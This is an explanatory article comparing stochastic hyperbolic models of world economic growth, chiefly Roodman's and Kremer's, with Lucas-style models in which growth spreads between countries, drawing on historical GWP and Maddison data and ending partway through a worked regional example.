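# Why economic growth took off at different times in different places: technology diffusion models and stochastic hyperbolic growth models

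## How world output grew, and where fast growth began

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, at constant prices. It grew very slowly for thousands of years, then began growing fast around the nineteenth century. Fast growth began in Britain and its neighbours and reached China and India more than a century later.

Economists model this record in two ways. In technology diffusion models, productive techniques spread from region to region, and each region's growth speeds up when they arrive. Stochastic hyperbolic growth models treat the world as a single economy whose growth rate rises with its size, and add random shocks. Both kinds of model have to fit one long series for world output and shorter series for individual countries.

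### The world series

Nobody recorded world output before the twentieth century, so researchers calculate earlier figures by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of average income. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a working paper from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) did this for dates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and, with less confidence, back to one million BCE.

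For population up to 1400 he used figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Such estimates rest on ancient censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming can feed per square kilometre. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the paper, quotes McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitting that they occasionally made numbers up. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is partly because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

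The figures for income per person come mainly from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent his career estimating past national incomes. Maddison gave world figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for increasingly frequent dates after that. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed $400 a year in 1990 prices, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Between these dates, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. He points out that this assumption is flawed. Europeans who survived the Black Death probably earned more than their parents, yet world income per person in the series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

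Growth in the ancient part of the GWP series comes almost entirely from population, so the assumed incomes matter less than one might expect. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population in the series rises from 4 million to 168 million, while income per person rises only from $400 to $467. From 1820 to 2009, by contrast, income per person grew more than tenfold and population 6.5-fold.

For the size of the errors Roodman borrowed a set of bands from HYDE, a database of past population and land use. They run from about ±1% for 2000 and later to ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. HYDE's compilers attach no probability to these bands, so they work better as a rough ranking of trust than as confidence intervals. Roodman turned them into weights, and an observation from 10,000 BCE counts about a third as much as a modern one in his fits. (Whether data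 this weak can test any model is a dispute of its own.)

The table below uses Roodman's GWP figures. The growth rates and doubling times follow from them by arithmetic.

| Period | GWP, start to end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 2.0 to 78 | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
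| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.8% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,600 | 3.7% | 19 years |

The first row is unreliable. It shows output rising by about a quarter in 5,000 years, which is far less than the error band at either end, so the true doubling time could be a few thousand years, or output may not have grown at all. The overall pattern is much more reliable, because GWP rose about 940-fold from the year 1 to 2019, and no plausible error in the starting figure could account for a rise that large.

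The acceleration was also uneven. Growth in the first millennium CE was slower than in the millennia before it, with GWP flat from 200 to 500. The period of the world wars interrupted the trend again, and since 1973 the world economy has grown more slowly than between 1950 and 1973.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows *exponentially* when its percentage growth rate stays the same. If y is output and s a constant, then

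dy/dt = s × y

and the doubling time never changes. Income per person in the United States comes close. Roodman puts its average growth since 1820 at 1.7% a year, which means a doubling about every 41 years.

The world series does not behave like this over the long run, because its doubling time shrank from millennia to decades. *Hyperbolic* growth is the simplest formula with that property. The growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy:

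dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives a percentage growth rate of s × y^B. The exponent B, called the *scale effect*, determines how strongly growth responds to the size of output. Growth is exponential when B = 0, but when B is above zero, each doubling of output takes 1/2^B as long as the one before.

If B = 1 and the first doubling lasts 100 years, the next lasts 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the whole infinite sequence takes 200 years. The formula gives infinite output at that point, which is called the *explosion date* of the hyperbolic curve. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must stop applying by then.

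### When each region took off

A *takeoff* is a shift from very slow growth to sustained fast growth, in a region or in the whole world. Income per person helps date a takeoff because it excludes growth that comes only from having more people.

The standard source is the Maddison Project, a group of researchers who continue Maddison's work. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) presents the latest release, which covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. It has close to 2,800 observations from before 1820, compared with 158 in Maddison's original dataset, but many of the new ones are indirect. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* page reproduces the database compilers' warning that no official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, and that much of the work on earlier centuries infers income from wages and the size of towns. The British series before 1700 covers only England.

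The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's release note, *The Maddison Project* (2024), dates the acceleration in world growth to after 1820. It estimates that average world income rose 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its 1820 level.

The regional figures below come from a chapter that Bolt and van Zanden wrote for the OECD, which uses the previous generation of the database. Both generations use Maddison's 1990 price comparisons for the early years, and in both American income reaches the British level in 1880, but they correct the British and American series for 1908–1950 differently. The regional figures are in 2011 dollars, so they can't be compared directly with the GWP series, which is in 1990 dollars. Subsistence is about $700 a year in 2011 dollars, compared with $400 in 1990 dollars.

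There is no agreed list of takeoff dates, and any list depends on the growth threshold chosen. A simple threshold dates takeoff to the first decade from which income per person rose by at least a third within thirty years, or about 1% a year. The dates in the last column come from applying this test to the chapter's figures, with some judgement where the result would be misleading.

| Region | Income per person, 1870 | 1950 | 2016 | Approximate takeoff |
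|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5,829 | 11,061 | 37,334 | 1780–1830 |
| Western Europe (including Britain) | 3,301 | 7,263 | 38,511 | 1820 (France, Germany) to 1880 (Italy) |
| United States | 4,803 | 15,240 | 53,015 | 1820 or earlier |
| Japan | 1,580 | 3,062 | 37,465 | about 1870; much faster after 1950 |
| China | 945 | 799 | 12,569 | about 1950; much faster after 1980 |
| India | 850 | 987 | 6,125 | about 1950; much faster after 1980 |
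| Sub-Saharan Africa | 800 (highly speculative) | 1,323 | 3,491 | about 1950; stalled 1980–2000, then resumed |

The test works poorly for Britain. It gives a date of 1830, later than France's, but British income in 1820 was already $3,306, against $1,809 in France, so a good part of Britain's rise had happened by then. Bolt and van Zanden date the United Kingdom's replacement of the Netherlands as the world's most productive economy to after about 1780. These figures seem to support only a range, from about 1780 to 1830, for the start of fast growth in Britain. Some of the French and German growth after 1820 may also have been recovery from the Napoleonic Wars.

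Within Western Europe, the dates span sixty years. Sweden passes the test from 1840, Spain from 1850 and Italy only from 1880. The test measures growth, not how rich a country was to begin with, and the Netherlands, though already rich, does not pass until 1900.

The contrast is starker in Asia. Between 1870 and 1950, income per person fell in China and rose by about 16% in India. From 1980 to 2010, it grew by about 5.5% a year in China and 3.8% in India. The Chinese figures follow a reconstruction by the economist Harry Wu, which gives lower growth rates than the official ones and a higher income in 1950 than those official rates would imply.

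Sub-Saharan Africa has the weakest data. Bolt and van Zanden grade their sources from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (proxies), and the region gets a 4 for 1820, 1870 and 1920. The data are better from 1950. Income rose by half between 1950 and 1980, fell slightly over the next twenty years, and then grew by about 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2016. Someone who emphasizes sustained growth could reasonably date the takeoff to 2000.

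### The frontier and the countries behind it

The *frontier* is the region or regions with the highest productivity at a given time. It has moved only a few times. The Netherlands was the frontier in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, followed by the United Kingdom. The United States took the lead between 1870 and 1880, according to Bolt and van Zanden, and by 1950 its income per person was about twice that of Western Europe.

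*Catch-up growth* is the fast growth of a poorer region that adopts techniques already in use at the frontier. Japan after the Second World War is the usual example. Its income per person grew by about 8.4% a year between 1950 and 1970, compared with 2.3% in the United States, but its growth slowed sharply in the 1990s. Roodman argues that because catch-up growth must stop once the gap closes, only growth at the frontier can permanently raise the world's average income. He uses France to represent the frontier over two thousand years because its records go back far enough and it was never very far from the lead in Roman or modern times.

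Bolt and van Zanden calculate the growth of world income per person with countries weighted by either output or population. Weighted by output, growth was 3.1% a year in the 1960s, 1.3% in the 1980s and 2.9% in the 2000s. Weighted by population, it was 3.5%, 2.1% and 4.2%, which makes the 2000s the fastest decade in the record. The population-weighted figures are higher because most people live in poorer countries, where catch-up growth was faster than growth in the rich countries at the frontier. Bolt and van Zanden note that theories in which people and their ideas drive growth predict an almost continuous acceleration, and that the population-weighted series comes much closer to this.

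### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Roodman describes his model of GWP as a "stochastic diffusion". In probability theory, a diffusion is a quantity that changes continuously by a systematic part plus random shocks, and economists use such models for share prices. Roodman's model has only one variable, world output, and no regions between which technology could spread. "Random growth process" is a plainer name that avoids confusion with technology diffusion.

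In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman also uses "diffuse" in its everyday sense, writing that innovations could pass from one person to another through language. He gives this as a reason to start the series after language evolved, but it is not part of his equation.

### One process or many

Growth in world output could have sped up in either of two ways. Perhaps a larger economy grows faster because more people and more output produce more new ideas, and the growth rate has climbed with the economy's size since the first farmers. The different dates at which regions took off would then be local detail within a single process. Or perhaps each region switches once from slow to fast growth, at its own date, and the world's growth rate rises as more regions switch. The sum of the regional curves could then look hyperbolic even though none of them is.

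## The stochastic hyperbolic model

The argument for a single accelerating process starts from the fact that ideas are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Everyone alive can use the same crop rotation, and inventing it takes no more work for a billion people than for a thousand. A larger population therefore gets more use out of each idea, and it probably has more ideas as well. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) showed that if better technology also lets more people live, population should grow faster the larger it becomes.

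### How population growth feeds on itself

Kremer starts with production. People work a fixed amount of land with the technology of their day:

y = A × P^α

Here y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer allows generously for the importance of land by setting α = 2/3. Doubling the population with no change in technology then raises output by 59% and cuts income per person by 21%.

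The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows while income per person is above some level m and shrinks while it is below. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the theory's central hypothesis: better technology brought only temporary gains in income, and in the end a larger population that was hardly any richer. Income per person is A × P^(α−1), so population settles where this equals m:

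P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3 the exponent is 3, and technology that is 10% better can support 33% more people at the same income. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of P = 1/(1−α) × growth rate of A

Last comes invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and because everybody can use them, technology improves twice as fast. If r is research productivity per person,

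growth rate of A = r × P

Putting this into the line before it gives

growth rate of P = r/(1−α) × P

A population of 200 million therefore grows at twice the percentage rate of a population of 100 million. Income per person stays at m, so output is m × P and grows at the same rate as population. This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of 1.

Kremer applies the equation to everyone who shares a pool of ideas, which need not be a country. He therefore doesn't count it against the model that China and India had enormous populations but produced little research in modern times. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians were rich because they could use what people elsewhere had invented. Kremer also considers whether poor people invent less. If they do, a sudden increase in population could slow invention by making everyone poorer, but with α = 2/3 this happens only if a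 person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over thousands of years this effect doesn't matter, because in a Malthusian world income stays roughly the same while population grows.

### If ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones, who also works on growth theory, raised a more serious difficulty. If technology grew in proportion to population, productivity growth should have climbed after 1945, and it didn't. Jones proposed a more flexible equation for research:

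dA/dt = r × P × A^φ

Kremer's simple version has φ = 1. When φ is below 1, the same research effort brings smaller percentage gains as technology advances, so ideas get harder to find.

Kremer put this equation into the Malthusian model, along with an exponent ψ on population. A value of ψ above 1 means that inventors help one another, and a value below 1 means that they duplicate one another's work. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

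P^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ))

and the whole exponent plays the part of B. Suppose φ = 0, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, B is still 2/3. For the acceleration to vanish, φ would have to fall to −2. Harder ideas weaken the feedback, but it is difficult to get rid of altogether, because a small improvement in technology supports so many more people.

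Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated regardless of population size. In that case, φ would have to be about 4 to match the population record, and a doubling of technology, such as occurred after the Second World War, would have raised technology's growth rate eightfold. No such increase occurred. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century and did not exceed 3.5% in the twentieth.

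The same model also explains the escape from Malthusian poverty. There is a limit to how fast population can grow in response to higher income, but technology improves at an increasing rate. Population growth eventually fails to keep up, and income per person rises. Kremer assumes, in line with studies of fertility, that people have fewer children once income passes a certain level, so rising income then slows population growth.

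Growth afterwards depends on φ. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at the constant rate ψn/(1−φ). Kremer shows that φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 would fit both the long acceleration of population and a modern economy with 1% population growth and 2% productivity growth. So the population mechanism can explain the historical acceleration and still lead to ordinary exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating once higher income no longer leads people to have more children, output must lead to new ideas in some other way.

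### The population record

Kremer tested the theory on world population from one million BCE to 1990. He regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.5 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the simple theory requires. Dropping the periods before 200 BCE hardly changed the slope, and growth also rose with population in three other sets of population estimates.

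The industrial revolution does not seem to account for the whole pattern, because population growth had sped up greatly before anyone built a steam engine. In Kremer's averages, population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The pattern is weaker in some centuries, notably those of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

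When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got 1.03 for the full period and 1.22 when he stopped at 1960, before population growth began to slow. Without his adjustment for the uneven length of the periods, the figures were 1.43 and 0.91. He warns against reading much into these estimates, since quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

### Solving for the explosion date

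For any positive scale effect, the hyperbolic equation is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

To solve it, divide both sides by y^(1+B), which puts everything involving output on the left:

y^−(1+B) × dy = s × dt

Integrating from today, when output is y₀, to a time t years ahead gives

y^−B = y₀^−B − sBt

The left-hand side is a convenient quantity to watch. As output grows, y^−B shrinks, and it does so by the same amount, sB, every year. Output itself is

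y = (y₀^−B − sBt)^(−1/B)

and it becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which takes y₀^−B/(sB) years. There is a simpler way to write this. The current growth rate g equals s × y₀^B, so the time left to the explosion date is

1/(g × B)

The explosion date can be calculated from the scale effect, B, and a single growth rate. If output grew by 0.1% a year in 1 CE and B = 0.55, the time left is 1/(0.001 × 0.55), or about 1,800 years, so the curve becomes infinite around 1820. This date is very sensitive to the growth rate. Roodman's series gives growth of only about 0.06% a year between 200 BCE and 200 CE, and at that rate the time left is a little over 3,000 years.

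The formula can be rearranged to give the growth rate at any time before output becomes infinite. With B = 0.55, the economy grows by 0.18% a year when 1,000 years are left, 1.8% when 100 are left and 18% when 10 are left.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this curve to world population estimates covering about 2,000 years. They found a scale effect very close to 1 and announced that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were joking. Still, the curve remained fairly accurate for a generation. It implies about 4.7 billion people in 1987, when there were about 5 billion. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* that year titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

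After that it failed, implying about 25 billion people in 2019, when the world had 7.6 billion. As of early October 2026, "doomsday" is about five weeks away, and there is no sign of it. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. It has since fallen by about half. Kremer's account of fertility would attribute this decline to incomes rising far enough for families to shrink.

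An explosion date also requires a particular form of feedback. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose 1988 model Kremer adapted, made growth depend on the logarithms of population and technology. In Roodman's summary, growth in Lee's version can accelerate forever while output stays finite at every date. Evidence that growth has sped up is therefore not enough to show that it follows a hyperbola.

### From people to output

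Roodman applies the argument to gross world product instead of population. Extra output no longer leads mainly to more people, but some of it pays for research, schooling and machinery, which can raise output further. He considers output a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate.

Roodman's companion essay illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large, so each stock grows from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output would rise 49-fold.

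The acceleration depends on some output being invested in technology. In Robert Solow's growth model, a standard part of economics since the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates that the economy does not influence, and output settles into steady growth. Roodman shows that steady growth in models of this family comes from that assumption. If output affects every input, constant positive growth is essentially impossible, and the economy tends either to decay or to explode.

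Jones proposes population growth as the most natural source of steady economic growth. Roodman objects that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. This objection is weaker than it looks because Americans use ideas from the whole world, and world population growth was rising for most of that time. Kremer makes the same point about Belgium's use of foreign ideas.

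Roodman's theory also links the scale effect to how hard new ideas are to find. He measures this difficulty with an exponent, roughly 2B − 1/(2B), that is zero when a given investment always produces the same amount of new technology and negative when it produces less and less. His preferred estimate of B implies an exponent of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18, so he finds no clear sign that ideas became harder to find over twelve thousand years.

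Recent evidence is much less favourable. Adapting a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman gets about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. His theory still allows explosive growth at that value, but the same conversion gives a B of only about 0.15. At the world's average growth rate for 2000–2019, 3.7% a year, the time left to the explosion date would be about 180 years instead of about 50. The date therefore depends heavily on whether the last century or the last twelve millennia is the better guide to the scale effect.

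The takeoff date in models with several inputs is very hard to work out except by simulation. Roodman simulated one such economy twice, each time starting with a large population and little else. The starting stocks of technology, capital and skills were set at 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second never escaped decline.

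But he also shows that as such an economy approaches explosion, each of its variables comes close to following the simple hyperbolic equation. He uses this result to justify modeling output alone and representing everything he cannot track as random shocks.

### Depreciation and random shocks

The resulting random growth process is

dy = (s × y^(1+B) + δ × y) dt + σ × √(y × y^(1+B)) dW

The first bracket is the systematic part, which consists of growth from reinvestment plus a constant percentage gain or loss. The last term contains the shocks, where dW is a random step that is equally likely to go up or down and is independent of all earlier steps.

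The table gives Roodman's preferred estimates, with output in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Parameter | What it measures | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| s | How much growth comes from reinvesting output | 0.000147 (0.000058) |
| B | How strongly the growth rate rises with output | 0.552 (0.049) |
| δ | Constant yearly loss (negative) or gain (positive) | −0.000034 (0.000127) |
| σ | Size of the random shocks | 0.0046 (0.0009) |

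Together, s, B and δ determine systematic growth. With these values, it is about 0.02% a year in 10,000 BCE, 0.16% in the year 1, 0.6% in 1820 and 7% in 2019.

The estimated loss, δ, is about 0.003% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Machines and skills wear out far faster. Roodman suggests that such a low rate can make sense if the stock of ideas, which people seldom lose, is what matters in the long run. A negative δ also creates a minimum viable size, below which losses outweigh reinvestment and the economy tends to shrink. The estimated threshold is about $70 million a year, far below the $1.6 billion the world produced in 10,000 BCE.

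The effect of σ relative to systematic growth shrinks over longer periods. In 10,000 BCE a typical yearly shock was about 0.5% of output, some thirty times the systematic growth for the year. But good and bad shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time. Over 100 years it reaches ten times a single year's shock, while systematic growth reaches a hundred times one year's. The two are equal after about a thousand years, and systematic growth dominates after that.

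Shocks have lasting effects in this equation because nothing pulls output back to an earlier trend. An economy that loses a tenth of its output to a plague continues from the lower level, and since its growth rate depends on its size, it also grows more slowly. A lucky shock that raises output by 10% shortens the time left to the explosion date by about 5%. This would bring the date forward by nearly 600 years in 10,000 BCE, when more than 11,000 years remained, but by little more than one year in 2019.

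Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable. Without shocks, y^−B falls in a straight line to zero. The shocks make its path jagged, and it then follows a type of random process that the mathematician William Feller analysed in 1951 and that economists use in finance. Output becomes infinite if y^−B reaches zero.

The drawback of this convenient form is that B now determines how the shocks grow as well as how the economy grows. For 2019, the formula implies a typical yearly shock of about 10% of output, but recorded annual GWP growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Roodman warns that the fixed form may misstate how much chance there was in economic history.

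### How the estimates are made

Roodman chooses the four parameters by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the values that make the recorded history as probable as possible. GWP was $274 billion in 1500. For any trial set of parameters, the equation gives a probability distribution for GWP in 1600, and Roodman finds the probability it assigns to the recorded figure of $350 billion. He then starts from $350 billion and does the same for 1700. Multiplying the probabilities for all 35 steps in his preferred series gives the likelihood of the whole series, except that he gives early observations less weight. A computer searches for the parameters that make this likelihood largest.

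Each prediction starts from the actual value at the previous date, so an error in predicting 1600 does not carry over into the prediction for 1700. The method also works with unevenly spaced data, which matters because the first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

Kremer used a simpler technique, relating average growth in each period to population at its start and treating the growth that population did not explain as error. Roodman objects that a shock in one decade changes growth in the next, so errors over a century cannot have the same pattern as errors over ten years. He compared Kremer's technique with maximum likelihood on artificial histories generated with B = 0.552. The estimates from Kremer's technique had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood. Roodman admits that theory guarantees this result when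 the data come from the equation that maximum likelihood assumes.

### Four versions of the GWP series

The paper is dated 15 June 2020 but appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the series. Each version starts in either one million BCE or 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 it includes either every year or only one year in ten plus 2019.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, counting from 2019 (standard error) | Chance of never exploding, counting from the start of the series |
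|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | 98% |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | 61% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | 15% |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | less than one in a billion |

In every version, the scale effect is well above zero and a statistical test decisively rejects exponential growth. Roodman gives two reasons for leaving out the earliest data. The figures before 10,000 BCE are especially conjectural, and people developed language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Before that, he suggests, a new way of making handaxes may have spread no faster than the descendants of whoever devised it. It would be surprising if the same four parameters described growth both before and after language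 developed.

The simulations support Roodman's view. He ran 99 histories with the first version in the table, beginning one million years ago. One took off within a quarter of a million years, and the other 98 never escaped decline. Humanity may have been very lucky, and perhaps only a lucky species would be around to study the question. Roodman also thinks the model is surely missing something substantial.

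Roodman uses one year in ten because the yearly figures since 1950 may include short swings, in which a strong year tends to precede a weaker one. The equation doesn't model these swings, so they make larger economies appear to grow more slowly, which lowers the estimate of B. The argument is reasonable, but the choice raises B in both pairs of estimates and brings the explosion date forward, by 19 years in one pair and 26 in the other. He says he only mildly prefers the last version. Errors in the early data make less difference, since scaling every figure up or down in line with its error band moves the preferred date only to 2043 or 2050.

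The standard error of eight years gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. This range reflects only how precisely the data locate the median date, assuming the equation is right. Roodman's calculation that the world economy has about a one in 10^69 chance of never exploding after 2019 rests on the same assumption. The chance is so small because shocks would have to drive output from $73.6 trillion down towards the threshold of $70 million, which almost never happens in his equation. Roodman had hoped that adding shocks would make an explosion merely possible, but they hardly changed the conclusion.

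The median explosion date of 2047 is so near mostly because the equation assigns a high growth rate to an economy as large as today's. Starting from systematic growth of 7% a year, the formula puts the explosion about 25 years after 2019, and the shocks push the median back to 28 years. Starting from the actual average for 2000–2019, 3.7%, the formula gives about 49 years. Someone who accepts B = 0.55 but thinks the recent slowdown will last would therefore expect a much later date.

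Roodman fitted the same equation to other series. For world population, he gets B = 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate, and a median explosion year of 2175, presumably because falling birth rates slow population growth. For world income per person, B is 1.7 and the median year is 2028, but the fit is poor. When he starts from the income of 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes before 6500 BCE. He also considers the equation less suitable for income per person because people reinvest output, and output per person is only a ratio.

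### Luck and the date of takeoff

Roodman ran twenty simulated histories with the preferred parameters, starting from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. They resemble the real record, with long stretches of slow, irregular growth followed by a steep climb. But one explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in a world that took off early, somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed.

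These simulated histories share the same parameters and starting point, so chance alone accounts for differences of 8,000 years or more. The median explosion year is 1527, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations. If the equation is right, the world economy was almost certain to take off eventually, but nobody in 10,000 BCE could have predicted the millennium. Historians who look for the reason takeoff came around 1800 rather than around 800 may therefore be trying to explain a chance event.

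How much weight this result deserves depends on the shocks in the first few thousand years, which mainly determine whether the equation produces an early or late takeoff. The data for that period are the poorest and the observations the fewest. The standard error on the median year of 1527 is more than 3,000 years. The general conclusion that early luck can have very large effects on timing when past growth speeds up later growth is more secure than any particular spread of dates.

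### What a single world economy leaves out

Kremer's mechanism includes both technology and population, and the gap between their growth rates explains why income stood still for so long and then rose. Roodman's equation has only output, and he points out that it may therefore fail to reproduce both the long stagnation and the rapid rise. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, instead uses a model meant to reproduce thousands of years in which living standards hardly changed while technology and population grew, followed by a dramatic rise in living standards within two centuries.

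The equation also has no natural limits. Roodman takes its prediction of infinite output at the explosion date as a sign that something the equation omits must start to matter before then. In one simulation with several inputs, he added natural resources that production uses up and that slowly renew. Growth took off about a thousand years earlier than without them, but then resources ran down and output collapsed to almost nothing. Growth can therefore accelerate for millennia without continuing to infinity. He does not offer the collapse as a forecast, partly because people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources become scarce.

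The model's most important omission for explaining why some places grew before others is geography. Roodman considered fitting the equation to separate continents, which could have provided independent tests before about 1500, but decided that the data would not support it. Eurasia accounts for so much of world output that a Eurasian series gives nearly the same results as the world series. For the Americas before contact with Europe, his source has only seven population estimates in 11,500 years, and he judges the African data no better.

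Kremer ran his regressions separately for Europe, China and India from 200 BCE to 1975, and in all three, population grew faster as it became larger. This is some evidence that the pattern holds within regions as well as for the world as a whole. But ideas had long spread between these regions, so they are hardly three independent cases, and population data are weak evidence of when income per person took off.

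The equation has only one economy, so an innovation raises productivity everywhere as soon as it appears. Roodman acknowledges that real innovations take time to adopt, and that these delays alone would keep output from ever becoming infinite. He treats this as a reason to expect output at the explosion date to be very large instead of infinite. But delays can also make growth take off later in some places than in others. Fast growth reached China and India more than a century after Britain, and nothing in his equation could produce such a gap.

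## Models in which industrial growth spreads between countries

A model can easily produce gaps of a century between takeoffs if each country has its own starting date. The clearest model of this kind is by the macroeconomist Robert Lucas. *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (Lucas 2000) simplifies an earlier model by Robert Tamura, simulates world growth since the industrial revolution and projects it through the twenty-first century.

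### Starting late and catching up

Lucas's model begins in 1800 with many countries of equal population. Each has an income of about $600 per person in 1985 prices, and none is growing. Then one country starts to grow at 2% a year and continues at that rate forever.

Each year, every other country that is still stagnant has some chance of starting to grow. Lucas sets this chance at about 0.1% a year early in the nineteenth century and lets it rise towards about 3%. At a constant 0.1% a year, only about one country in ten would start growing within a century, compared with about nineteen in twenty at 3%. Most takeoffs in the model therefore happen in the twentieth century.

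A country that starts late grows faster than the leader:

follower's growth rate = 2% + 2.5% × ln(leader's income / follower's income)

The extra growth comes from catch-up. The logarithm measures the proportional income gap. It is zero when the two incomes are equal, about 0.7 when the leader is twice as rich and about 2.3 when the leader is ten times as rich.

Suppose a follower starts in 1900. The leader has been growing at 2% a year for 100 years, so the log gap is 2 and the leader is about 7.4 times as rich. The follower's growth rate is 2% + 2.5% × 2, or 7%. The log gap then shrinks by 2.5% of its size each year, so it halves about every 28 years. By 1928, the log gap is 1, the follower has 37% of the leader's income and its growth has slowed to 4.5%. By 1955, it has 61% of the leader's income and is growing at 3.25% a year.

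The same formula gives the path of a country that starts at any other date:

| Year of takeoff | Growth at the start | Share of leader's income in 2000 | Share of leader's income in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (leader) | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1850 | 4.5% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1900 | 7% | 85% | 99% |
| 1950 | 9.5% | 42% | 93% |
| 2000 | 12% | 2% | 72% |

In this model, a country's income depends only on when it started growing. No country overtakes the leader, but those that have started growing don't stay far behind. Starting a century later makes a very large difference to a country's income for two or three generations, but almost none after that.

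### How the world can accelerate when no region does

The spread of growth between countries also makes the world economy grow faster, even without catch-up. In a simple example, three regions each produce one unit of output a year until 1800, when one starts to grow at 2% a year while the other two stay at one unit.

World growth is 2% a year multiplied by the growing region's share of world output. That share is one third in 1800, so world output grows by 0.67% a year. By 1900, the region produces 7.4 of the world's 9.4 units, and world growth is 1.57% a year. World growth more than doubles over the century, although each region's growth rate stays constant.

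These numbers could easily pass for hyperbolic growth. If Y is world output in the same units, the world's growth rate is

2% × (1 − 2/Y)

which rises as Y rises. The scale effect at any moment, meaning the percentage rise in the growth rate for each 1% rise in output, is 2/(Y − 2). It equals 2 in 1800, 0.27 in 1900 and 0.1 in 1950. Somebody who took the growth rate and scale effect of 1800 and applied the formula for the explosion date, 1/(g × B), would expect infinite output in 1875. The same calculation gives a date around 2135 if made in 1900, and around 2500 if made in 1950. The explosion keeps receding because the scale effect comes only from the changing mix of regions, and it disappears as the growing region comes to dominate the total.

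In this example, the second region takes off in 1900 and the third in 1950, both following Lucas's catch-up formula. The table gives world growth and the standard deviation of log income across the three regions, a common measure of inequality. The growth rates for 1900 and 1950 include the region that starts that year.

| Year | World growth per year | Inequality between regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.67% | 0 |
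| 1850 | 1.15% | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 2.32% | 0.94 |
| 1950 | 2.73% | 1.30 |
| 1960 | 2.74% | 1.01 |
| 2000 | 2.55% | 0.37 |
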